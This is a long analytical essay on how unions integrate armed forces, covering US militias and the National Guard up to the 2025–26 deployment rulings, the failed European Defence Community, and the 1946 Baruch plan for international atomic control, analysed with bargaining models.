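| Civil War, 1861 | States at first, then the two national governments | The two presidents, over regiments that states had raised | Governors, in practice |
| Dick Act, 1903 | Washington, increasingly | As in 1812 | States that did without federal money could ignore its conditions |
| Dual enlistment, 1933 | Mostly Washington | As in 1812 | No governor, once Congress had declared an emergency |
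| *Perpich*, 1990 | Washington, almost entirely | As in 1812 | Governors, if training would leave them short in a local emergency |

President Washington first used the power to call out the militia in 1794, when he sent almost 15,000 militiamen against a tax revolt in Pennsylvania. The rebels dispersed without a battle.

The system worked much less well in the War of 1812, which New England opposed. The governors of Massachusetts, Connecticut and Rhode Island refused to hand over their militias. They argued that nobody had invaded the country and that militiamen should serve only under officers their own state had appointed. The highest court of Massachusetts agreed. The governors still defended their coasts, but they generally kept command and paid much of the cost. In the winter of 1814–15 New England delegates met at Hartford and demanded the right to spend federal taxes on their own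 defence. They hinted at secession, but the war ended before anything came of it.

The Supreme Court rejected the governors' argument in *Martin v. Mott* (1827). Jacob Mott was a New York militiaman who had ignored a call-up in 1814 and refused to pay his fine. The court held unanimously that the president alone decides whether an emergency exists, and that his decision binds everybody else. The ruling settled the law for a private soldier but gave the president no practical way to make a governor cooperate.

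In April 1861 Abraham Lincoln asked the states for 75,000 militiamen to put down the secession of seven southern states. Slave states still in the Union rejected the request, and four of them (Virginia, North Carolina, Tennessee and Arkansas) joined the Confederacy. Both sides then fought mostly with volunteer regiments that the states recruited and organised.

After a chaotic mobilisation for the war with Spain in 1898, Congress replaced the Militia Act with the Dick Act of 1903. The new law gave state forces federal money and equipment in return for accepting federal inspection, drilling regularly and organising themselves like the regular army. These forces became the National Guard. In 1916 Congress began to pay guardsmen for drills and made them swear an oath to the United States as well as to their state.

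The most important change came in 1933. Since then, anyone who joins a state's Guard has also joined a reserve of the United States Army. The Guard's own leaders wanted this. In 1917 the government had drafted guardsmen as individuals, which permanently removed them from their state forces. Under the 1933 law, whole units could go to war and return to the states afterwards. The choice between joining as units and joining as individuals, which divided the Syrian army and the Kurdish-led forces, also mattered to the states and the federal government, even though they were on good terms.

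From 1952 the president needed a governor's consent to put guardsmen on active duty when there was no emergency. In the 1980s some governors refused to let their troops train in Central America, and in 1986 Congress barred governors from withholding consent for a mission abroad over its location or purpose. Minnesota's governor, Rudy Perpich, sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against him unanimously in *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990). It reasoned that a guardsman on federal duty has temporarily left the state militia, so the state's constitutional right to train the militia does not apply to him.

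Apart from the Civil War, this looks like the gradual consolidation that Powell's theory allows. Each step shifted power only a little, and several gave the states money or the Guard security. A state that had accepted federal pay for decades would have found it expensive to give up that money, so the arrangement became harder to reverse even though no single step was irreversible. The Civil War is a large exception, because the Union settled by force whether a state could leave with its troops.

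### Does a shared army hold a union together?

Harvey argues that people largely come to feel they belong together after they share an army, whereas many scholars assume the feeling comes first. When one authority decides who is a soldier, whom he fights for and who equips him, the older forces disappear, along with the loyalties attached to them. Harvey also argues that a union in which several governments can raise troops is unstable, because each member has both a claim to sovereignty and the means to fight for it.

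Ronald Krebs argued in 2004 that military service does little to change how soldiers think about their nation, and that veterans mostly keep the beliefs they had when they enlisted. Harvey replies that his own argument rests on organisations, not on the psychology of individual soldiers. This avoids the objection but makes his claim about identity harder to test.

Harvey rates military integration from 0 to 4 on six aspects, including command, weapons and budgets. The American states average 1.16 during the Revolution and only 0.5 under the Articles of Confederation, so they agreed on a much stronger union when their forces were less integrated than in wartime. This is another difficulty for his argument, which treats the decision to integrate as the turning point. The states must have had reasons to trust one another before they made that decision.

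The events of 1861 fit the second half of his thesis better. The regular army had about 16,000 men, only 929 of them stationed east of the Mississippi. The seceding states had militia officers, volunteer companies and officials who knew how to raise troops, and they had months to prepare after Lincoln's election. Harvey quotes the military historian Russell Weigley, who thought the citizens' militia made the war possible by giving the states enough strength to fight one another.

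Every state had a militia, but most did not secede. The divided system had lasted since 1789. In the winter of 1832–33 South Carolina declared federal tariffs void and raised 25,000 volunteers, and Congress defused the crisis with a compromise. Four slave states stayed in the Union in 1861 with much the same militia laws as their neighbours. Slavery explains which states left, and when, far better than their militias do. State-run forces help to explain why secession led to a war between large armies rather than a police matter.

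The regular army is also hard to reconcile with Harvey's claim about identity. It was the most integrated force in the country, and many of its officers had trained together at West Point. Yet more than a quarter of the officers left to serve the Confederacy, though very few of the enlisted men did.

The long peace since 1865 does not clearly support the thesis either. For 38 years after the war, the states ran their militias under the Militia Act of 1792, and none tried to secede again. Defeat and the end of slavery had removed the means and the main reason for secession well before the Dick Act. Harvey himself says militia reform became possible only after the balance of power had shifted to Washington, which suggests that integration followed a secure union at least as much as it created one.

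Integrating state forces into the federal military did matter in later disputes. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas, Orval Faubus, used the state's Guard to keep nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower took the Guard into federal service and sent in paratroopers. Guardsmen who had blocked the students then protected them under federal orders. A state force like those of 1861 might well have obeyed Faubus instead.

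### The deployments of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 President Trump took about 4,000 members of California's National Guard into federal service against the wishes of the governor, Gavin Newsom, and sent them to Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. He also sent about 700 Marines, as Fitzgerald (2025) reported in *Federal judge rules Trump's use of National Guard in L.A. was illegal*. Similar orders for Oregon and Illinois followed. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in KIOS's *Behind the front lines of the legal battle against Trump's National Guard* (2026) that "this had never happened before". Presidents had overruled governors several times between 1957 and 1965, but they did so under the Insurrection Act, which lets the president use troops to enforce the law in some emergencies.

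Trump used a different provision, dating back to the Dick Act, that lets the president call up the Guard in an invasion or a rebellion, or when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". A federal judge, Charles Breyer, quickly blocked the California order, but three appeals judges suspended his ruling and held that courts owed the president great deference. Other judges relied on that decision, and on government data that later proved false, when they let the Portland deployment go ahead. Their colleague Jay Bybee urged the full court to reconsider and wrote that there was "no greater threat to the sovereignty of the states" than federal control of their domestic affairs. The Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026) recounts this history.

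The decisive case came from Illinois. On 4 October 2025 Trump called up 300 members of the state's Guard, and the next day he federalised Texas guardsmen and sent them to Chicago. A judge blocked the deployment on 9 October, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025). In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), decided on 23 December by six votes to three, the majority refused to lift the block. Its reasoning had four steps:

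1. "Regular forces" probably means the military, and not civilian agents such as immigration officers.
2. The president must therefore be unable to enforce the law with the regular military before he can call up the Guard under this provision.
3. That condition makes sense only where the military may lawfully enforce the law, and the Posse Comitatus Act forbids this unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it.
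4. The government named no such law. It claimed an inherent power to protect federal staff and buildings, but it also maintained that such protection does not count as executing the laws.

Justice Alito objected in dissent that Illinois had not made this argument in the lower courts and that the majority had added a limit Congress never wrote. The majority left open whether courts can review a president's claim that an emergency exists.

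Trump announced on 31 December that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland. The same day, an appeals court order returned command of California's troops to Newsom. Davis Vanguard's *Trump Administration Concedes Court Battle over California National Guard* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that federal forces might return "in a much different and stronger form".

The Illinois ruling was an emergency order. *SCOTUS rules Trump can't send National Guard to Chicago without governor's permission* (Lonsdorf, 2025) described it as applying only to that case, but it has had a wider effect. On 23 October 2026, the three appeals judges who had let the Los Angeles deployment proceed ruled two to one that it had been unlawful. The majority found no honest basis for calling the protests a rebellion. Fox LA's *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules*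 reports that they also rejected the claim that no court could review the president's decision. The dissenting judge, Mark Bennett, thought the court should not have ruled at all, because the administration wanted to drop its appeal.

### Does the original safeguard still work?

In Madison's estimate, state militias outnumbered federal troops by seventeen to one, but federal troops now outnumber the National Guard by about three to one. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty, while the Guard has roughly 430,000 members, who rely on federal pay and equipment and also belong to a federal reserve. About twenty states also maintain separate defence forces, which the president cannot call up as he can the Guard, but these are small and serve mainly in disasters.

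Madison also assumed that the states would stand together against federal abuse, but in 2025 they divided by party. Texas's governor supported sending his troops to Illinois. The Anti-Federalists had feared that one state's militia would be used in much this way. Republican governors in Tennessee and Louisiana welcomed deployments in their own cities. A governor who agrees to a deployment can usually keep command of the troops while the federal government pays, and this arrangement also avoids most of the legal limits that stopped Trump in Illinois.

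A governor who opposes federal control of the state's guard must now rely on a lawsuit. Lawsuits worked in 2025 in that the administration lost and returned the troops, but how quickly the states got relief mattered a great deal. Illinois stopped the deployment within five days, though its guardsmen remained under federal control. California waited more than six months to regain command, and by early September all but about 300 of the troops had already left Los Angeles. A court ruling also protects a state only if the president obeys it, whereas Madison wanted a safeguard that would work even if the president did not.

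The states keep some power in daily life through their police, which the president cannot take into federal service as he can the Guard. As in Bosnia, the force most used from day to day stayed under local control. But the police could not resist an army, and the recent rulings do little to restrain one. Justice Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result in the Illinois case, pointed out that the court did not limit the president's powers under the Insurrection Act or his claimed authority to protect federal property with regular troops. He thought the decision could lead presidents to use the regular military more and the Guard less.

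## The European Defence Community

In 1952 Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed a treaty for a European Defence Community (EDC), with one army, one budget and one executive. The treaty would have merged most of their armed forces at once, whereas the American states in 1787 kept their militias and let a federal army grow beside them. France had proposed the EDC, but the French National Assembly stopped it on 30 August 1954, after four of the six countries had ratified the treaty.

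### The problem of 1950

West Germany had no army in 1950. Allied troops occupied it, and it did not belong to NATO, the alliance that the United States, Canada and ten European countries had founded a year earlier. After the Korean War broke out that June, the United States had to prepare for a possible conflict on two fronts and, as the Robert Schuman Foundation recounts, pushed the Europeans towards a stronger defence that would include Germany. In September the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, offered more troops and a supreme commander in return for German divisions.

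German armies had invaded France in 1870, 1914 and 1940. The French prime minister, René Pleven, answered Acheson in a speech on 24 October, *Statement by René Pleven on the establishment of a European army* (Pleven, 1950). He accepted that Germany should contribute to a defence from which it would benefit, but argued that German divisions under a German defence ministry would sooner or later become a national army again and revive German militarism. This was a commitment problem, because a later German government with an army might break any promise West Germany made in 1950.

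Pleven had hoped that Europeans would get used to pooling coal and steel before they discussed defence. Because of the Korean War he could not wait, so he proposed pooling soldiers in the same way. A European defence minister, answerable to the member governments and an assembly, would run a common army with a common budget. Countries would contribute troops "at the level of the smallest possible unit", so that no German force could act alone.

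The plan treated its members unequally. Countries that already had armies would keep command of any forces they did not merge into the European army. West Germany had no army, so all its soldiers would serve in the European one, while France would still have an army of its own.

### The treaty of 1952

In the talks that followed, the French wanted the largest single-nation unit to be a combat team of 5,000 to 6,000 men. The Germans replied that a workable fighting unit needed two such teams. The six governments settled on a unit slightly larger than the Germans had asked for. In the U.S. Senate's *European Defense Community Treaty* (1952), an English translation of the treaty, the basic land unit is the *groupement*, whose men all come from one country. An infantry groupement could have up to 13,000 men in peacetime and 15,600 in war. The treaty mixed nationalities starting one level up,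 in army corps that combined groupements from different countries under a mixed headquarters.

A groupement was about the size of a small division, and a government could in principle have recalled one. The treaty made this harder by leaving most supply and maintenance to the mixed corps. A German groupement that broke away would have had tanks and guns but soon run short of fuel, ammunition and spare parts.

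A nine-member Commissariat would have replaced Pleven's defence minister. The governments would jointly choose its members for six-year terms, with no more than two from any country, and the members could not take instructions from any government. The Commissariat would train and station the army, make most appointments and place weapons contracts. A Council of Ministers would supervise it, and each government would have a veto in the Council over the size of the common budget, its own contribution and the appointment of senior commanders. But two-thirds of the Council could overrule a country that objected to the Commissariat stationing troops on its soil.

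Once units were ready, they would be at the disposal of NATO's supreme commander in Europe, who has always been an American. He could check their training and equipment in peacetime and would take full command in war. Members would therefore have handed peacetime command to the Commissariat and wartime command to NATO.

Members could not keep national armed forces except for certain purposes:

- defending territories outside Europe, including the units at home that relieved those troops, and ships to protect the sea routes;
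- international missions in Berlin, in Austria or for the United Nations;
- guarding the head of state;
- policing, as long as police forces and gendarmeries were no larger than that task required.

A government could also take back part of its contingent to deal with unrest at home, and only had to inform the Council. The six countries thus kept the forces they used every day, as the Republika Srpska did when it gave up its army. For most of them, *d*, the harm from losing everyday use, would have been small.

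The treaty formally ruled out discrimination between members, but it suited some better than others. The largest exception, for overseas territories, was useless to West Germany, which had none. The rules on arms production were similarly unequal. Nobody could make weapons without a licence from the Commissariat, and licences for the most dangerous kinds in "strategically exposed areas", which in practice meant West Germany, required the Council's unanimous agreement.

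### Four ratifications

West Germany had the most to gain. The day before the six signed the EDC treaty, it signed another with the United States, Britain and France to end the occupation. The legal scholar Robert Schütze explains in *On Reviving the 1952 European Defence Community* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that this second treaty would take effect only once the EDC did. West Germany had no army yet, so it would regain its sovereignty by agreeing to merge forces it still had to raise. The Bundestag held its last debate on the EDC treaty on 19 March 1953 (Deutscher Bundestag, *255. Sitzung*, 1953) and approved it by 224 votes to 165 (The Spectator, *Towards the E.D.C. Treaty*).

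None of the smaller countries could have defended itself with its own army. Belgium's foreign minister, Paul van Zeeland, told the Senate that Belgium could neither stay isolated nor defend itself, and that NATO was not enough. The Senate approved the treaty by 125 to 40, according to TIME's *Western Europe*. TIME's *Luxembourg* reports a vote there of 46 to 4, with only the Communists against. Luxembourg was to contribute three infantry battalions and one of artillery. According to Lak (2018), the Dutch signed reluctantly because they disliked supranational institutions and wanted the Americans and British included. Their parliament nevertheless finished ratifying on 20 January 1954, before Belgium on 12 March and Luxembourg on 7 April, according to *European Defense Community Treaty* (1954), a summary in the journal *International Organization*.

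Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had little military power to put at risk, so they needed less trust in their partners than France did. Italy's government also supported the treaty, but its parliament never voted on it.

### The vote of 30 August 1954

French governments put off a vote for more than two years and asked for extra protocols. In August 1954 a new prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, asked the other members to suspend the supranational rules for eight years and to mix only the troops stationed near the front, mostly those in Germany. This would have restored much of the inequality in Pleven's original plan. The four countries that had ratified the treaty refused and made a counterproposal.

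The debate opened on 28 August. CVCE's *Débats de l'Assemblée nationale du 30 août 1954* (1954) reports that the treaty's supporters tried to adjourn the debate, while opponents moved a *question préalable*, a motion to reject a text without further debate. Édouard Herriot, an 82-year-old former prime minister, spoke for the motion. It passed by 319 votes to 264, with Mendès France and his cabinet abstaining, according to TIME's *France*. Papers Past's *Final Vote*, a newspaper report from that night, gives the same count but calls it unofficial.

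### Why France refused

Several explanations are plausible, and two other votes by the same Assembly, elected in 1951, help to test them. In December 1951 it approved the coal and steel treaty, whose institutions were much like the EDC's, by 377 votes to 232 (CVCE's *Table comparing the votes cast during ratification of the ECSC Treaty* (2011)). In December 1954 it approved the EDC's substitute, which gave West Germany a national army, by 287 to 260.

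The December 1954 vote makes it hard to attribute the EDC's defeat to fear of Germany alone, since deputies who feared German soldiers above all should have preferred the EDC to its replacement. But the Assembly had voted down part of the new settlement a few days earlier, and the British government had warned that Germany would rearm whatever France did. Some deputies probably voted for the replacement because they no longer believed they could prevent a German army.

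The coal and steel vote suggests that supranational authority was not the main obstacle either. About 110 fewer deputies supported supranational authority when it applied to the army. Herriot told them that the treaty "would be the end of France", a claim that would not have been plausible about the coal and steel community. He also complained that Germany could leave the defence community and France could not. The treaty gave neither country a right to leave during its fifty-year term, so he was probably thinking of a reunified Germany that might not consider itself bound. Either way, he worried that the merger would be hard to reverse. If France regretted it, the country would have to rebuild an army it had already dissolved.

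Herriot said he would have rejected the treaty for Britain's absence alone. The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, had joined the French and American foreign ministers in declaring an "abiding interest" in the community, according to ALCIDE's *The European Defense Community (EDC)*, but he had not promised to keep British troops on the continent permanently. After the French vote he made a promise close to that, and the Assembly accepted the settlement that contained it. This supports Herriot's complaint, but the settlement also let France keep its army, so it is unclear which of the two mattered more.

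The war in Indochina, France's colony in south-east Asia, also made the EDC less attractive to France, because keeping soldiers there could reduce its voting weight. At first France, West Germany and Italy would each have had three of the Council's fourteen weighted votes. Later each country's weight would have been the average of its share of the money and its share of the soldiers. If France and Germany each paid 30 percent of the budget, but Germany supplied 40 percent of the soldiers and France, with many of its own in Asia, only 20 percent, Germany's weight would be 35 percent and France's 25. France would also have needed the consent of NATO's supreme commander to move troops from the common army to a colony in an emergency. But the fighting in Indochina stopped in July 1954, less than six weeks before the French vote on the EDC, so the war explains France's long delay better than its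 final decision.

The historian Emmanuel Mourlon-Druol stresses that tensions in Europe had eased. Stalin died in March 1953 and the Korean War ended that July, which made German rearmament harder to accept. In the model, the benefit *b* had shrunk. But the Bundestag approved the treaty two weeks after Stalin's death, and the other three countries finished ratifying after the Korean armistice. The smaller Soviet threat made refusal safer for France, but France must have had other reasons to refuse. The loss of its army and the lack of a British commitment fit the three votes best.

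### The substitute

Eden called for an alternative within two days. Governments signed the new agreements in Paris on 23 October 1954, and all the parties had ratified them by 5 May 1955, when the occupation ended. West Germany joined NATO the following day. The agreements had four main parts:

1. West Germany could raise an army of twelve divisions, as planned under the EDC. It would assign its combat forces to NATO, and a national defence ministry would run them in peacetime.
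2. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer declared that West Germany would not make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. It also gave up making long-range missiles, strategic bombers and larger warships, unless NATO's commander asked for a change and two-thirds of its European partners agreed.
3. West Germany and Italy joined Britain, France and the Benelux countries in the Western European Union, which had an agency to check arms levels and production on the continent.
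4. Britain promised to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the continent for as long as a majority of these partners wanted them there.

This arrangement imposed less outside control than the EDC would have. West Germany recruited, trained and paid its own soldiers, but it built no national command that could have run a war without NATO.

### Why the unequal restriction passed

Under the EDC, France would have had to give up most of its own army in Europe to restrain Germany's. The arrangement that replaced it restrained only Germany. It passed because Germany had no army to lose and the countries that wanted the restrictions kept their own armies.

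The model leads to the same conclusion with invented numbers. Suppose West Germany's chance of prevailing in a conflict was 0.1 without an army and would be 0.3 with a restricted army inside NATO. The concession would make it stronger, so the lowest *q* it needs is below zero, and it should accept even if it does not trust its new allies at all. France's chance might fall from 0.5 to 0.3 under the EDC, and it might lose another 0.1 in everyday use of its army. With *b* at 0.05, *x* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.1, France would need to be 83 percent sure that its partners would keep their word.

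Adenauer also had a reason to offer limits that nobody had forced on him. Fearon argued that a rising state can remove a rival's reason to act early by giving up part of its future strength. The form of the offer probably helped too, because a declaration by the chancellor looked less like punishment of a defeated country than a French ban would have. The declaration covered only the manufacture of these weapons in West Germany, so it left room for American nuclear weapons on German soil.

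The settlement has lasted. West Germany's partners lifted the limits on conventional weapons in stages, the last of them in the 1980s, and Germany again renounced atomic, biological and chemical weapons in the treaty that allowed reunification in 1990. But its partners never had to rely on the promise alone, because large American and British forces stayed in the country throughout the Cold War. The bargain was also possible only before West Germany rearmed. A country that already has an army or nuclear weapons would have to give something up to accept the same terms.

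### Coal, steel and the core of the state

Coal and steel had military as well as economic importance in 1951, since armies could not fight without them. Pleven himself presented pooling these industries as a guarantee that nobody would use them for aggression. France's Communists opposed it as hostile to the Soviet Union, according to CVCE's *Ratification of the ECSC Treaty* (1997). But the new High Authority in Luxembourg mostly regulated markets. The mines and mills kept the same owners, and a government that fell out with the High Authority still had them on its territory. West Germany also escaped stricter Allied controls on the Ruhr, its industrial heartland.

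The political scientists Philipp Genschel and Markus Jachtenfuchs offer a broader explanation of why armies differ from markets. In *More Integration, Less Federation* (2016), they study "core state powers", meaning coercive force, public finance and public administration. Businesses that want to sell across borders drive market integration, but they have much less interest in who commands an army. State elites and voters matter more in decisions about core state powers, and both are likely to see a power transferred to a European body as a loss for their own state. Genschel and Jachtenfuchs argue that when European governments cooperate on these powers, they usually regulate one another's forces and budgets rather than create common ones.

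The agreements of 1954 fit this account closely, because they regulated a German army rather than creating a European one. The four ratifications fit it less well, because those parliaments were willing to give up a core power, as were the eleven countries that gave up their currencies for the euro in 1999. A state seems to value such a power more when it can do more with it alone, and France could do more with its army than Belgium could.

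### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and Donald Trump's return to the American presidency in 2025 have brought back the problem that the EDC was meant to solve. In *European Defense Integration after Trump's Re-Election*, Fabbrini (2024) proposed reviving the treaty, arguing that the four old ratifications are still valid, so only France and Italy would have to add theirs. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *That boost needed by the European Defence Community*, Mauro Del Barba of the small Italia Viva party introduced a ratification bill in Italy's lower house, and the Senate has a similar one.

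Schütze thinks the treaty is legally dead. All six signatories replaced it with the Western European Union in 1954, and under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a later agreement on the same subject can end an earlier one. Fabbrini and Mayer (2026), in *Why the European Defence Community Can Be Revived*, reply that the signatories never formally abandoned it and that France only postponed its decision with a procedural motion. The second point is weak, because the Assembly's president announced after the 1954 vote that ratification was rejected. Another difficulty is that the treaty's fifty-year term would have expired more than twenty years ago if the treaty had taken effect when the six intended.

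Even if Fabbrini and Mayer are right about the law, the ban on national armies remains. In Verfassungsblog's *Again, the European Defence Community Is Dead, Let It Rest in Peace* (2026), Schütze points out that in 2009 Germany's Constitutional Court treated control of the military as a central part of statehood. West Germany gave up little by accepting the EDC in 1953, but Germany now has an army to lose and plans to spend about €900 billion on rearmament.

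The rival proposals leave national armies in place. Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, favours a treaty between governments with a European Security Council at its centre. Others want a smaller group of countries to cooperate more closely under the existing EU treaties. The European Parliament's 2023 plan goes furthest, with a permanent force under EU command and majority voting, but this force would exist alongside national ones. EU governments have agreed to a more modest measure, a fund set up in May 2025 that offers up to €150 billion in loans to buy arms for national armies.

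European governments have so far responded to the renewed Russian threat mostly by enlarging their own forces, not by reviving the merger. This may count against the view that France refused in 1954 mainly because the Soviet threat had eased. The evidence is weak, though, because NATO still lets European countries refuse a common army without facing Russia alone, which would change if the United States left. The old treaty would be ill-suited to protecting Europe after an American departure, since it gives wartime command to NATO's supreme commander. Fabbrini and Mayer answer that NATO's founding treaty doesn't require him to be an American. They also warn that national rearmament is reviving France's worry of 1950, a large German army under a government its neighbours might not trust, now that the far-right Alternative for Germany is gaining support.

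## The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand them and the factories that made them to an international authority. The Soviet Union, which was secretly trying to build its own bomb, would have had to stop. It rejected the terms, and the plan had effectively failed by the end of the year.

The offer followed from promises that governments had already made. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defence against the bomb and that no country could keep a monopoly on it. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. To prepare the American position, the secretary of state, James Byrnes, appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee recruited five consultants, including David Lilienthal,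 the head of the government's Tennessee Valley Authority, as chairman, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. In March 1946, after about seven weeks, the consultants delivered a report soon known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) started with the idea of banning atomic weapons and sending inspectors to check compliance, but unanimously rejected it. Peaceful and military work share most of their steps, so if every country ran its own mines and reactors, little more than a promise would keep a country from turning its power programme into a bomb programme.

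Inspectors would also need to know as much as the engineers they were watching, because they could not look for a plant that used a process they didn't know about. A single plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need an estimated 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank and keep track of scientists, probably including students. The consultants doubted that able people would want the job, and thought Americans would resent foreign inspectors as much as anyone else would. A government that feared its neighbour was cheating would also have a strong reason to cheat.

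The 1946 plan proposed barring all countries from dangerous atomic work. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits, and would run the mines, refineries and plants that produced material for bombs. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. Countries could still do most other research and operate safer reactors under licence.

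Inspection would then become much easier, because any uranium mine that the Authority did not run would be illegal, and an illegal mine is easier to spot than the misuse of a lawful one. The method depended on the physical fact that nobody could produce atomic energy on a large scale without uranium.

The Authority could not have defended its plants against their host countries, and the consultants expected any United Nations guard to be little more than a token. They therefore proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries. If a government seized those on its territory, the other countries would be alerted and could take over similar plants on theirs. In the model's terms, this dispersal would keep *p′* from falling far without relying on a guarantor.

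But the same plants would bring every host closer to being able to build a bomb. The consultants hoped to reduce this danger by "denaturing" the fuel in licensed reactors so that nobody could use it in weapons. Such denaturing is not technically possible, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which studies the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI.

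### Baruch's changes

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and insisted on shaping the policy himself. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces the speech he gave to the United Nations commission on 14 June.

Baruch kept the Authority but made punishment central. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure" penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such a penalty, so Baruch proposed that no country should have a veto to protect itself in atomic matters. He argued that there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months.

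Zaidi and Dafoe write that the possible punishments included atomic attack. Baruch's speech does not mention atomic attack, but it left the severity of the penalties to the treaty's signatories. Baruch was also less definite than the consultants about mines. He wanted uranium under the Authority's "dominion" but let the form of control vary with the deposit, which allowed private companies a larger role.

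Several Americans thought the veto was the wrong thing to fight over. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would collapse anyway. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, added that the other countries would then be free to act as they saw fit, even to go to war. This is persuasive as far as American security goes, but the Soviet Union still had reason to care about the veto, because a majority verdict against it would have given an American attack some legal cover.

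### Controls first or prohibition first

Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones after an adequate system of control was working and the penalties were in place. On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council, where the veto still applied, would organise the exchange of scientific information and see that members complied.

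Each order left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the two countries would have moved through roughly these stages:

| Stage | What the United States would hold | What the Soviet Union would hold | If the Soviet Union stopped | If the United States stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty talks | Bombs, factories and most of its secrets | A secret programme | The United States has lost perhaps a year of its lead | The Soviet Union has lost almost nothing |
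| World survey of uranium | Bombs, and probably factories still making more | A programme with fewer secrets | The United States keeps its monopoly and what it has learned | The Soviet Union faces an armed rival that knows where to strike |
| Authority builds plants abroad | Bombs and trained engineers | Plants it could seize | The Soviet Union might have a bomb within a year | The United States still has its bombs |
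| Bombs given up | Plants it could seize and the most experience | Plants it could seize and a larger army in Europe | Both race to rebuild | Both race to rebuild |

The United States could have backed out at any stage before the last and still been the only country with bombs. Barnard and colleagues wrote openly that the United States would be in a favourable position if the scheme collapsed halfway. The Soviet Union would have taken its main risk at the second stage, and could not have reversed it, because a uranium mine cannot be made secret again once others know about it. Wallace complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this order of stages a hidden American veto and attribute it to Baruch, but the consultants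 had also wanted to begin with raw materials.

The Soviet order would have exposed the United States just as badly, which had already sent most of its soldiers home and whose leaders were counting on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of western Europe. American engineers could have built new bombs, but only after somebody discovered Soviet cheating, and Gromyko's proposal gave little assurance that anybody would. In Powell's terms, giving up the whole stockpile within three months would have been a very large shift in power in a single period.

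Trading bombs for information in small steps would not have solved the problem. The United States kept the number of its bombs secret, and it had fewer than twenty even in 1947. Giving up the first few would have done little to reassure the Soviet Union while others remained, so the decisive step would still have been giving up the last few.

The Soviet Union could also gain by waiting. In Fearon's model the United States was the declining side, because it was going to lose its monopoly whether or not it signed a treaty. Two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had predicted in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. If it waited, the Soviet government could therefore expect to have its own bomb, which was better than the international balance the Americans were offering, and it would not have to admit any inspectors.

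In Fearon's account, a declining side may prefer to fight early, and some Americans, including Generals Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, did call for attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. But another world war would have been enormously destructive. If fighting destroyed 40 percent of the prize, Powell's threshold for war would rise from the earlier 0.25 to about 0.67. American officials also expected their lead to last much longer than it did, which made both war and a treaty seem less urgent.

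### The vote and the arms race

At the end of December 1946, the commission approved a report based on the American plan. Ten members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Security Council still had to act on the report, and the Soviet Union had a veto there. According to a press account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the proposed treaty kept Baruch's ban on vetoes and let the commission decide when each stage was complete.

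The voting also showed why the Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised its delegation, had warned that any international controlling body would in practice probably be American, and the commission's ten-to-two split gave his warning some support.

In June 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspection of declared mines and plants, which would have stayed under national control. Most of the other members judged this inadequate, and by 1948 the talks were deadlocked. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. By 1959 the two superpowers had more than 10,000 warheads.

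### Why the plan failed

Baruch is the easiest person to blame for the plan's failure, and Truman soon regretted appointing him. Baruch chose friends who knew little about atomic energy as his advisers, and he stressed the veto so much in public that he could hardly compromise on it later. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

However, better drafting would not have met the main Soviet objection. In its first detailed attack on the plan, *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, concentrated on the stages and asked why the United States could keep making bombs through most of them. The consultants had left that possibility open before Baruch was involved. Gromyko's counterproposal included no international owner, so the Soviet Union was also refusing the Acheson–Lilienthal plan.

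Stalin's determination to have a bomb explains more. He committed himself fully to the Soviet programme after Hiroshima and does not seem to have feared an arms race. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, but added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his. If so, Stalin's determination was partly a response to American policy and is difficult to separate from it.

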